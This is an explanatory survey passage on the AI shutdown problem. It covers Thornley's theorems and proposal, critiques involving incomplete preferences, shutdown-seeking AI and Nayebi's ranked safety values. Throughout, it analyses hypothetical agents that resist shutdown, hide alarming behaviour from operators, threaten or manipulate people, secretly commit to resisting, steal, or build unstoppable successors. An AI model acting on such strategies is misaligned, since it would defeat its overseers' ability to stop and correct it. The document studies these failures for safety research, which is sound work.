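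The objection has some support from people who want to build such agents. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* accepts that the problem is hard but expects developers to avoid it by making instruction-following the agent's goal, so that shutting down is one more instruction to follow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown instruction formally in a version of the off-switch game. The human tells the robot what she prefers and whether to shut down, and the robot can block a shutdown or cause one. The robot's payoff depends on how well it satisfies human preferences, so the model assumes the concern for people's wishes that a critic of the theorems expects real agents to have.

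### How reliable is a trained aversion?

Thornley objects to proposals of this kind because nobody can yet tell whether training has made an agent care about the right thing. Suppose developers put an agent in an environment where it can block a human's way to the shutdown button, and give it less reward when it does. After a while it always lets the human through. The agent may have learned not to interfere with shutdown, or only to avoid blocking people by standing in doorways.

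A capable agent would have many other methods. Thornley mentions hiding behaviour that people would object to, making promises or threats, building a decoy button, recruiting other agents, and creating versions of itself that ignore the button. The last of these brings part of D4 back into the problem. Developers could train against each method they thought of, but the agent might then acquire separate aversions with gaps between them, and the Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent would accept losses to find those gaps.

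The concept the agent has to learn is also complicated. In Thornley's example, an agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user isn't. To tell the two apart, an agent needs to know a good deal about what people want. He gives four reasons why training might fail to teach the concept: developers may reward the wrong things, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can check which lesson it learned, and it may start working against its developers partway through training.

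Even a perfectly general aversion to manipulation might be too weak. Suppose the agent counts manipulation as a loss of 50. In the first example, preventing a press gained it 4, so it would leave the button alone. But the gain is 0.4 times the value of continuing, so the agent will interfere once continuing is worth more than 125. If continuing was never worth more than 100 in training, developers would not have seen the agent interfere.

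This only partly answers the critic. A general respect for people's wishes is probably easier to instil than a special aversion to touching buttons, because developers can train it on many kinds of requests unrelated to shutdown. But the belief argument works only if the agent's own goals include avoiding the harm that people are worried about. For an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips, an urgent request is evidence that someone will press the button, but not that carrying on will produce fewer paperclips. If the request raises the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9, and the agent can still cut it to 0.1, preventing the press now gains the agent 8 instead of 4, which makes it more likely to resist.

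Before anyone makes a request, the agent's beliefs and trajectory are as the First Theorem describes. An agent that treats requests as evidence of harm, and wants to avoid that harm, has a reason to let people make them, as the robot in the off-switch game does. An agent that merely dislikes disobeying lacks this reason, and it can avoid disobedience by making sure that nobody asks, for instance by hiding whatever would alarm its operators. This would violate D2 and condition 2 of the narrower problem, even though the agent never defies an order.

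The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Thornley claims that developers can't currently be *sure* an aversion will hold, and that training one in can be at most part of a solution. The theorems and the two ways an aversion can fail support this claim well, and it is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a shutdown button. Concluding that a catastrophe is *likely* requires further evidence that capable agents will be indifferent to people's wishes, or that their concern for those wishes will give way when the stakes are high. The theorems assume that indifference, so they can't be evidence for it.

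Critics who want to offer reassurance would need to show that an agent's respect for requests rules out methods of interference it was never trained to avoid, holds at stakes far above those in training, and stops the agent from blocking requests before people can make them.

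## Can an agent lack preferences about when it is shut down and still be competent?

Thornley's Second Theorem applies only to agents with complete preferences. In his 2025 paper, Thornley therefore gives up Completeness and proposes training agents that have no preference between a short life and a long one, however much either is improved.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make her prefer that pot. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. Thornley (2023) uses these examples in *There are no coherence theorems* to argue that having to choose doesn't make a person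 indifferent, because she may choose arbitrarily.

Thornley defines a machine's preferences by its behaviour. An agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it always chooses $X$ over $Y$, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. It has a preferential gap if it chooses at random between $X$ and $Y$, and also between $X$ and a slightly better $Y^+$, but always chooses $Y^+$ over $Y$. No utility function can describe these choices, because $X$ would need the same utility as both $Y$ and $Y^+$, while $Y^+$ would need a higher utility than $Y$.

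When people have no preference between two options, a large enough change to one of them usually creates a preference. Thornley has no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, with or without chocolate chips in the mint, but he would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it. His proposal for machines requires a lack of preference that persists however much one option improves. He sees no reason why there should be a limit on how much an option can improve without creating a preference.

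### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley calls his condition POST, for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. It has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose an agent makes paperclips and has four possible trajectories. Two are short and yield 3 or 2 paperclips, and two are long and yield 8 or 7. The agent prefers 3 to 2 among the short trajectories and 8 to 7 among the long ones. It has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, even if the long one would yield eight million paperclips.

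POST does not specify the agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length, so an agent that wants more money in its user's bank account can satisfy POST as well as one that wants paperclips. Thornley considers this POST's great advantage over training an agent to be averse to resisting shutdown, because that aversion would have to reflect what people want. POST only requires the agent to choose at random between trajectory lengths, and designers could train it to do so with a reward called DReST.

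### From trajectories to gambles

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between a short life and a long one need not resist shutdown half the time, because a capable agent never has to choose between guaranteed lengths. Resisting might give it a 99% chance of the long life and allowing shutdown a 1% chance, but both lengths remain possible either way. He calls such gambles same-length lotteries, although their probabilities differ.

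He argues that a competent agent must give every possible length of its life a probability above zero. If an agent gave some length a probability of zero and updated by conditionalisation, no evidence could convince it that its life would have that length. It would also bet everything it had against that length for nothing in return.

POST therefore has to be extended from trajectories to lotteries. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences only between same-length lotteries, and derives this from POST and three further conditions:

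- **Negative Dominance.** If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.
- **Acyclicity.** Its preferences never run in a circle.
- **Non-Arbitrariness.** Suppose the agent has any preference between two lotteries whose possible lengths overlap only partly. Then it also prefers $F$ to $G$ whenever $F$ is sufficiently likely to give a trajectory it prefers and never gives one it likes less.

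Negative Dominance rules out preferences between lotteries with no length in common. For partial overlap, Thornley uses a circle of six options. Three states of the world are equally likely, and each entry gives the money earned and the length of the life:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
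| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option earns more than the next, and F earns more than A, in two of the three states, where the lives are the same length. In the third state the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference between the outcomes. If a two-thirds chance of a better outcome were enough for the agent to prefer an option, it would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on through F to A, which would violate Acyclicity. With more states, the same argument works for any required probability below 1.

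### Why the agent won't pay for a longer life

Under Thornley's next condition, If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, an agent that has no preference between several outcomes will not pay to change their probabilities. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide which of five flavours a customer gets, and she has no preference between any of them. If the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, Thornley expects her to refuse, and he expects competent agents to do the same.

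He also expects training to encourage it. The user of a coffee-fetching robot presumably doesn't mind if it chooses at random between two identical cups, but would mind if it spent her money bribing the barista for the right-hand one.

This condition and the restriction to same-length lotteries together imply Neutrality. Take two lotteries $X$ and $Y$ that give positive probability to the same lengths. If the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$ given each length, and prefers $X$ given at least one, it always chooses $X$. This choice doesn't depend on how probable each length is, so the agent never sacrifices anything to change those probabilities.

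Suppose the paperclip agent can leave its shutdown button alone or resist. Resisting costs it one paperclip whether its life turns out short or long, but makes a long life more likely:

| Action | Chance of a long life | Paperclips if short | Paperclips if long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Resist | 0.9 | 2 | 7 | 6.5 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser resists shutdown because resisting has an expected utility of 6.5, compared with 5.5 for leaving the button alone. A neutral agent compares the two options separately for each possible shutdown time. It leaves the button alone because that yields 3 rather than 2 at one time and 8 rather than 7 at the other.

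### Investing for the future

Neutrality about when it is shut down doesn't tell an agent how to choose between two actions when one is better if it is shut down early and the other is better if it is shut down late. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. A useful agent should normally choose the second option, so Thornley adds conditions that settle such cases.

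For each length $i$, the agent's preferences between lotteries of that length must satisfy the usual axioms of expected-utility theory, so a utility function $u_i$ can represent them. To put these functions on a common scale, Thornley compares coin tosses between a short life and a long one. An improvement to the short life and an improvement to the long one count equally if the agent is exactly indifferent between them when each life has a probability of one half.

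He also assumes Transitivity and a weak principle about substitution: the agent doesn't mind replacing part of a lottery with something it likes exactly as much, provided the replacement has the same probabilities of each length. Together with Neutrality, these conditions imply Neutrality+. The agent always chooses $X$ over $Y$ if

$$\sum_i u_i(X_i) > \sum_i u_i(Y_i),$$

where $X_i$ is what $X$ offers given length $i$. In the paperclip example, leaving the button alone scores $3 + 8 = 11$ and resisting scores $2 + 7 = 9$. Investing scores $0 + 3 = 3$ and taking the money now scores $1 + 1 = 2$, so the agent invests.

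Designers could weight the lengths unequally, giving the short life a weight $w$ and the long one $1 - w$. The agent would then behave as if these weights were the probabilities of the two lengths and nothing it did could change them. It would invest if $3(1-w) > 1$, or $w < 2/3$. It would leave the button alone whatever the weights, since doing so is better at both lengths.

These weights come from training and don't change with the agent's beliefs. An agent with equal weights would still invest if it learned that it was 99% likely to shut down before the investment paid off, for an average return of three cents instead of a dollar. Thornley criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for making hopeless investments of this kind. A Neutrality+ agent avoids them only to the extent that its trained weights suit its actual chances of shutdown.

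The 2015 agent with the correction term behaves as if the probability of a press were zero. If a short life means a press, this is like setting $w$ to 0. The 2015 agent also leaves the button alone in the paperclip example, because 8 is more than 7. But if another plan yields 8.1 paperclips in a long life and none in a short one, the 2015 agent chooses it for the extra 0.1. A Neutrality+ agent with equal weights rejects that plan, because it scores 8.1 and leaving the button alone scores 11. Giving the short life some weight gives the agent a reason to care what it achieves before an early shutdown, which the 2015 agent lacks.

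### Obeying the signal

Neutrality could make a robot careless about its own safety if being wrecked counted as an early shutdown. Thornley therefore suggests defining shutdown as the moment the agent receives a particular signal. He imagines a rubbish-collecting robot that can cross a busy road immediately, with a 50% chance of being incapacitated, or wait one step for the traffic to clear. The shutdown signal will come at step 5 either way. Crossing immediately yields 2 units of work on average and waiting yields 3, so a neutral robot waits.

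This definition leaves a gap in D1, the requirement to shut down when somebody presses the button. POST removes the agent's reason to spend resources avoiding the signal, but none of Thornley's conditions determines what the agent does once the signal arrives, so a hardware cut-off or separate training has to make it stop. The definition also treats cutting the power without sending the signal as damage, as in the car example, rather than as a shorter life. The agent would lose work, so it could have a reason to protect its power supply.

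### Can resistance be free?

To derive D2 (do not prevent the press), Thornley adds a principle he calls Maximality: the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest. An agent that satisfies this and Neutrality never resists shutdown if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at one or more. He expects this to hold almost always, because resistance uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals.

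One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It would have left a button anywhere else alone, so several independent ways of sending the shutdown signal should be enough protection.

A more serious exception arises when surviving an attempt at resistance would tell the agent that it is powerful. It may then expect to achieve much more in a long life that follows resistance:

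| Action | Chance of a long life | Paperclips if short | Paperclips if long | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Resist with many resources | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Resist with few resources | 0.1001 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Neutrality no longer favours allowing shutdown, and an agent with Neutrality+ and equal weights resists shutdown. Thornley points out that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent makes only a feeble attempt, which hardly affects its chances of survival. He also expects such evidence to matter less as the agent learns how powerful it is, and to be partly offset because surviving after allowing shutdown suggests that people will let the agent carry on.

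This is reassuring if effective resistance takes a lot of resources. But an agent that could disable its button with a single command might be able to resist effectively using very few. Thornley's proposal can address this case with the trained aversion to resistance that was too unreliable on its own. Even a weak aversion makes resistance less attractive at every length, so allowing shutdown is more likely to be the better action.

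### Recklessness and good news

By the same reasoning, an agent has no reason to give anything up to bring about an early shutdown, which addresses the most direct violations of D3 (do not cause the press). But the agent also has no reason to avoid behaviour that makes people want to press the button. Thornley considers an agent that can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100 either way. Theft leads to an early shutdown 99% of the time and honest work 1% of the time, so theft brings in about $3 on average and work about $100. A neutral agent steals anyway, because theft brings in more both if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it is not ($102 rather than $101).

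Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down and retrain it, for instance to value obeying the law. On his proposal, only POST has to be right the first time, and people can correct the agent's other preferences later. This is an advantage when the harm is a small theft, but it is worth much less if the first reckless act causes harm that nobody can undo.

The problem of managing the news also returns, because a neutral agent evaluates its actions given each length, and its actions can change which events go with which length. In a case that Thornley adapts from the 2015 paper, a coin toss will give the agent good or bad prospects. It can build a robot beforehand that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the result is good:

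| Action | Early shutdown, worth $2 | Late after a bad result, worth $2 | Late after a good result, worth $5 | Average given late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

An early shutdown is worth $2 whether or not the agent builds the robot, so the agent builds it if it costs nothing. If the agent weights short and long lives equally, it would pay up to about 42 cents in each. An agent that ignored early shutdowns, as the 2015 agent does, would pay up to 83 cents. Counting early shutdowns therefore reduces the incentive to build the robot in this example but doesn't remove it.

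Thornley doesn't expect this to cause much trouble in practice. Once the coin has landed, an agent that satisfies Neutrality won't give anything up to resist shutdown, so it can manage the news only by committing itself in advance. Every commitment requires some sacrifice, and the agent will choose the kind that requires the least, even if people are likely to notice and shut it down. If it can commit itself secretly and with little sacrifice, he thinks it will mostly arrange to shut itself down after anything except the very best news. This is less dangerous than resistance, though it still violates D3.

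### Successors and useful work

Thornley's argument for D4 (build only successors that also obey shutdown) relies on software being easy to copy. An agent that wants help can copy itself, and the copies will also be neutral. To make equally capable helpers that were not neutral, it would probably have to train them, and it would then face the problem of getting them to do what it wants. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

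This argument is plausible for helpers that resemble the agent, but it doesn't cover the machines on the 2015 building site. Unstoppable software yields 10 instead of 9.99 however long the agent runs, so a neutral agent that cares only about construction will write it. Any damage the machines do after the shutdown signal falls outside the agent's trajectory. Designers could train the agent to value stoppable machines while it runs, and POST would allow this, but they would have to specify that value themselves, as Holtman did with his penalty.

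D5 (otherwise maximise $U_N$) holds only in a modified sense. The agent does as well as it can for each possible shutdown time, but gives up gains that depend on changing that time. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this a high safety tax, meaning performance lost for the sake of safety. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and overlooks that paying makes jail less likely.

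Thornley considers a similar case, in which a shady character wants $10 to protect a parked car. The owner should pay if paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely, because she would rather lose $10 than have her windshield smashed. Thornley's agent, by contrast, does not prefer a long life to a short one, so it makes no mistake in its reasoning. This answers the objection that the agent is confused, but the user still loses the money.

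Some of that loss is unavoidable if people want the agent to leave its shutdown button alone. In the paperclip example, the agent gives up an average of one paperclip by not resisting, and no design could recover it without allowing resistance. The theft example is different, because the user would have liked the agent to behave well and stay in service. Neutrality treats both cases alike because it doesn't distinguish between running longer by resisting shutdown and running longer by giving nobody a reason to shut the agent down.

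### Can somebody exploit the gaps?

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent with them can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines arguments of this form, in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which choices it would face. If capable agents avoid such losses by completing their preferences, Thornley's Second Theorem applies to them again, and they will usually care when they shut down.

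A sequence suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang works like this for the paperclip agent:

1. The agent has a certain short life that yields 3 paperclips. Somebody offers to exchange it for a certain long life that yields 8. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. If it does, somebody offers to exchange the long life for a certain short life that yields 2. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.

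If the agent accepts each offer half the time, it has a one-in-four chance of ending with 2 paperclips in a short life, although it prefers the 3 it started with.

*There are no coherence theorems* replies that the agent's preferences don't force it to accept both offers. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the short life with 3 paperclips, it refuses the one with 2 and keeps the long life. It then ends up with 3 paperclips in a short life half the time and 8 in a long life half the time.

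The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided they are transitive and the agent can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down an option $A$, and the policy later ruled out $B$ because the agent preferred $A$ to $B$. Suppose also that this left only $C$, which the agent liked even less than $B$. By Transitivity, the agent would prefer $A$ to $C$ too. It would have foreseen that every later option was worse than $A$, so it would have kept $A$ instead of turning it down.

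The essay also disputes the claim that theorems prove that agents must maximise expected utility or lose something they value. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is Completeness. The theorem does not mention exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The Complete Class Theorem concerns inferior policies but assumes Completeness. Gustafsson argues for all four axioms, but his arguments for the three besides Completeness also assume it.

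An agent that follows this policy can keep its gaps without exposing itself to a sure loss of this kind, but training may not produce such an agent. Some philosophers also object that an agent's preferences shouldn't depend on what it has turned down. Thornley answers that it hardly matters whether the agent is irrational in this sense if designers can build it. Thorstad cites Adam Bales (2025), who challenges the representation of artificial agents as goal-maximisers. If Bales is right, the step from capability to expected-utility maximisation needs further support even apart from money pumps.

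### Bargaining towards complete preferences

Even if nobody can force a loss on the agent, it might gain by completing its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it would. Their agent is a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Two friends, John and David, share a pizza and value some of the toppings differently:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
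| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree to give up these vetoes. John would then lose 1 on the first change and gain 2 on the second, while David would gain 2 on the first and lose 1 on the second. After one change of each kind, both would be better off.

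The agreement can be unfair if one kind of change comes up more often. Suppose there are 100 chances to change from mushroom to anchovy and 300 to change from anchovy to pepperoni. David would then gain 200 and lose 300. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random contract, under which David gives up his veto with probability one third. He then expects to allow 100 of the 300 changes, and each friend expects a net gain of 100. Anchovy is as common as before, and pepperoni has replaced some of the mushroom.

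The same method would apply to a short life worth 2, a better short life worth 3 and a long life worth 8. The agent could randomly acquire a preference either for the long life over the worse short one or for the better short life over the long one. With the right probabilities, long lives would be as common on average as before, but the agent would now have preferences between lives of different lengths, so it might accept losses to resist or seek shutdown.

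Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list several weak points. The committee members must have similar beliefs about which trades will come up, and the contract may need to change as they learn more. They also ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which makes more sense if a designer or a training process chooses the preferences beforehand. The argument therefore gives a reason to worry that ordinary training might remove gaps, at least from an agent that, unlike Thornley's, refuses every trade it doesn't positively prefer.

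*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) shows that another rule avoids the loss without completing the preferences. The agent considers whole plans and sets aside those it finds unacceptable. From the rest, it never picks one worse than another that was available earlier. In Chang's sequence, this rules out swapping the long life for the short life worth 2, because the agent could have kept the short life worth 3. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule and planning backwards from the end never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Avoiding such losses therefore doesn't require complete preferences, contrary to Wentworth and Lorell's general conclusion.

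An agent that follows such a rule may still come to act as if its preferences were complete. After the first swap in Chang's sequence, it always keeps the long life and rejects the worse short one, just as an agent that preferred long lives would. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary. He proves that some sets of options remain unranked for agents that encounter choices they hadn't imagined, however many choices they face.

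A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this only moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The objection matters for shutdown because people need an agent that will let them stop it halfway through a plan, and a random choice at the start doesn't give them that.

According to Thornley's account, though, his agents wouldn't face Chang's sequence once deployed. The sequence offers lives whose lengths are certain, and he argues that competent agents only ever choose between lotteries with the same possible lengths. Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over such lotteries. The gaps in its preferences matter during training, when they lead it to ignore the probabilities of different lengths.

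A money pump against agents that violate a different axiom, Independence, is harder to dismiss. Under Independence, an agent that prefers $X$ to $Y$ also prefers a chance of $X$ to the same chance of $Y$, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same. Neutral agents violate this axiom in the coin example. After a good result, the agent would rather allow shutdown than spend resources resisting it. Before the toss, it prefers a plan to resist after a good result, provided resisting takes few enough resources. It may therefore want to change its own preferences before the coin lands, so that it will carry out the plan. Thornley replies that such changes will probably be difficult and take a lot of resources, and that an agent making them as efficiently as possible would probably do so openly.

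His two defences are also in tension. He wants the agent to be able to stick to a plan so that it can keep its incomplete preferences, but he relies on it to change its mind once the news arrives so that it doesn't manage the news. An agent that stuck to every plan could decide before the toss to resist after a good result, and then do so without building a robot. Designers would need to train the agent in the narrower policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, without also teaching it to keep commitments it no longer prefers.

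## What other designs for a shutdownable agent have been proposed?

POST leaves an agent with no preference about when it stops. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead proposes an AI whose only final goal is to shut down.

### An agent that wants to stop

Soares and colleagues showed that an agent will try to get its shutdown button pressed if shutting down gives it more utility than its task can. Goldstein and Robinson accept this behavior and drop D3, the requirement that the agent not cause the press. They propose an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If this AI had free access to its button, it would shut itself down at once and do no work. Its makers therefore put an obstacle between the AI and the button, creating what Goldstein and Robinson call an unfriendly environment. The makers remove the obstacle when the AI has done what they asked, so the AI works in order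 to be shut down.

The obstacle also serves as a tripwire, because an AI that becomes able to overcome it will shut itself down and so reveal the capability. For example, designers who fear that an AI might learn to hack could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack a cryptographic code, and offer to open it once the AI has completed its tasks. The AI then has to do the tasks unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down. An AI with an ordinary goal might instead use the same skill against people. Designers who worry about internet access could put the shutdown instructions on a website, and those who worry about disobedience could order the AI not to shut down.

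This works only if getting past the obstacle takes nearly the same abilities as causing harm. An AI that could break into a hospital's network but not into the safe would not trigger the tripwire. A weaker lock would catch this AI but might also let it shut down before it had done anything useful. Goldstein and Robinson would accept that, because an AI that stops too early harms nobody and its designers can try again with a better lock.

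The goal of shutting down also avoids a problem with other goals that look modest. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so even after making a million it has a reason to gather resources and make more. An AI that wants to shut down can't take further precautions once it has done so, but it could take them beforehand, for instance by overpowering anyone who might interrupt its attempt. Goldstein and Robinson answer that this would be less reliable for the AI than simply trying to shut down, since people might stop it, and people who noticed could always let it shut down immediately.

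The main objection to an AI that wants to be shut down comes from the 2015 paper, which warned that an agent that can't reach its button may frighten people into pressing it. Such an AI might be dangerous, or people might shut it down so often that it would be useless. Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a fault in the AI's environment that designers can fix. For example, if an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, people switch it off and build the next version so that misbehaving serves its goal less well than working does. One method is a slow shutdown, in which people cut the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but don't yet turn it off.

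Suppose, for example, that the AI loses 1 point for every hour before it shuts down. Doing its job would get it shut down in 10 hours and making a threat would get it shut down in 2, so it makes the threat. If people respond to every threat by delaying shutdown by 20 hours, the AI loses 22 points by threatening and only 10 by working, so it works. An AI that didn't care when it shut down would need a different penalty, such as a lower chance of ever shutting down.

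The slow shutdown works only if the harm stops when the computing power falls. If an AI had planted a program to do damage until its makers shut the AI down completely, they would have a strong reason to give in. Goldstein and Robinson reply that a decisive objection would have to show that no effective environment is possible, though they allow that this might be true for a superintelligent AI. This reply puts the burden of proof in the wrong place for a safety measure, because designers need a positive reason to think an environment will be effective. Goldstein and Robinson's plan to learn from failures also assumes the first threat does no permanent harm.

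The AI has little trouble meeting D1 and D2 (shut down after a press and do not prevent it), because it wants to be shut down. D5 changes completely, because the AI values its task only as a way to earn a shutdown. For D4 (build only successors that also obey shutdown), Goldstein and Robinson argue that an AI that builds helpers faces the same control problem as its own makers, so it would probably choose helpers that seek shutdown too. But this gives the AI a reason to control its helpers only until it has earned its own shutdown, because it doesn't care what they do afterwards.

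Goldstein and Robinson concede that the AI might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it is not corrigible in the broader sense of letting people change its goals. Training could also instil a slightly different goal than intended. An AI that learned to value pressing the button might disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. An AI that counted every similar system as part of itself might try to destroy the world to keep them all off.

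Developers could avoid losing useful work by using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test their training methods, and then deploying AIs with other goals. But the deployed AIs would have no tripwire, and a training method that had safely produced one goal might fail with another.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the task as a goal but ranks it last of five. The setting is the off-switch game in which the human and the robot see different things. Here the robot can also send the human messages. It scores each option on five separate components. The weights in the last column are an invented example for a task worth between −10 and 10:

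| Component | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 73 |
| Switch access | minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works | 43 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 42 |
| Low impact | minus the average change in other things worth preserving, such as the power supply | 41 |
| Task | what the result is worth to the human | 1 |

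The robot maximises the weighted sum. Call the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, in descending order, and let $B$ be the largest size the task score can have. Nayebi requires

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $|c_{\min}|$, at most 1, sets how heavily side effects count. The example takes it to be 0.5. Acting without approval then loses the robot $2 \times 73 = 146$ on deference. Even if acting took the robot from the worst possible score to the best on truthfulness, low impact and the task, it would gain only $84 + 41 + 20 = 145$. Switch access doesn't enter this comparison because waiting leaves the switch as it was.

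Under these conditions, Nayebi's Theorem 1 states that in a single round the robot always waits, keeps the switch working, doesn't lie, avoids side effects and otherwise does the task as well as it can. Nayebi counts this as meeting D1, D2, D3 and D5. The result holds however badly the human judges and however the information is divided between her and the robot, so the reversals that Garber and colleagues found can't occur. Nayebi's robot gets points for waiting even if the human's answer is worthless, whereas the robot in the original off-switch game waits because it can learn something from her answer.

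The truthfulness score gives the human only limited protection. It penalises false statements, so a robot that says nothing gets a perfect score. The robot uses its task score to choose among true messages, and it will pick the ones most likely to get her to approve whatever that score favours. If the task score is wrong, the robot could mislead her without saying anything false. She also has to approve every action, which would take up a lot of her time.

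A real system would have to learn these scores from data. Nayebi's Theorem 2 limits the chance that the robot fails to wait, lies or causes side effects to

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

The three $\Delta$s are the margins by which the weights satisfy the conditions, $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the robot's plan falls short of the best one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned sum. In the example, the margins are 1, 23 and 0.5, so a combined error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of about 3%. Designers could widen the margins by using larger weights, but these would also magnify any error in the components they multiply.

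Nayebi concludes that the remaining problem is the ordinary one of learning accurate scores, and suggests using signals that developers can already compute for language models, such as tests of factual accuracy. In the abstract, Nayebi refers to mean-squared error, which can be small even if the error is large in a few rare cases. But the theorem requires a limit on the error in *every* possible history, including situations that training never covered, which is much harder to establish.

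### Many steps and many successors

A further theorem covers robots that act over many steps and create other agents. It requires every margin to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces a score's value. This is far more restrictive than it looks. The margin for side effects is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the conditions on the weights make the sum in brackets larger than $4.5\,\alpha_4$. The requirement can therefore hold only if $9\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, which means that $\gamma$ is below 0.1.

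Such a robot would rather discover one fact now than ten at the next step. Under Thornley's Third Theorem, some impatient agents can leave their buttons alone, but they would be of little use. This robot is even more impatient than they are. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but this also raises the sum in brackets, so it can't lift the limit. The many-step guarantee, as printed, doesn't cover a robot that plans ahead.

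Nayebi secures D4 by defining the action that creates a new agent so that it also gives that agent the same five components. On the 2015 building site, this would help only if writing software for the machinery counted as creating an agent. People also couldn't simply inspect each successor for safety, because Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. One could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if some given program eventually stops running, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but it can't rule out later misbehaviour.

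Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five 2015 requirements in every environment where the agent can replace its reward with a much larger constant and where some disasters earn it a positive reward. Nayebi uses this result to argue for separate components. But the robot still adds the components up and maximises the total, so it would have the same reason to replace that total with a larger constant if it could. Nayebi therefore wants designers to hard-wire the components, and the guarantees no longer hold if an attacker changes them.

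### Should obedience outweigh any amount of work?

Nayebi's ranking depends on finite weights and on a known limit to what the task can be worth. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a 2025 paper, gives a reason to avoid finite weights. In its model, a robot is told to shut down or stay on, and can obey or defy the instruction. The paper assumes that the value of shutting down and the value of the task are independent, so that they add up. It proves that the robot will obey regardless of the task only if the value of shutting down changes with the instruction.

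The simplest such utility adds a bonus $b$ for complying:

| Instruction | Robot stays on | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | task value + $b$ | task value |
| Shut down | task value | task value + $b$ |

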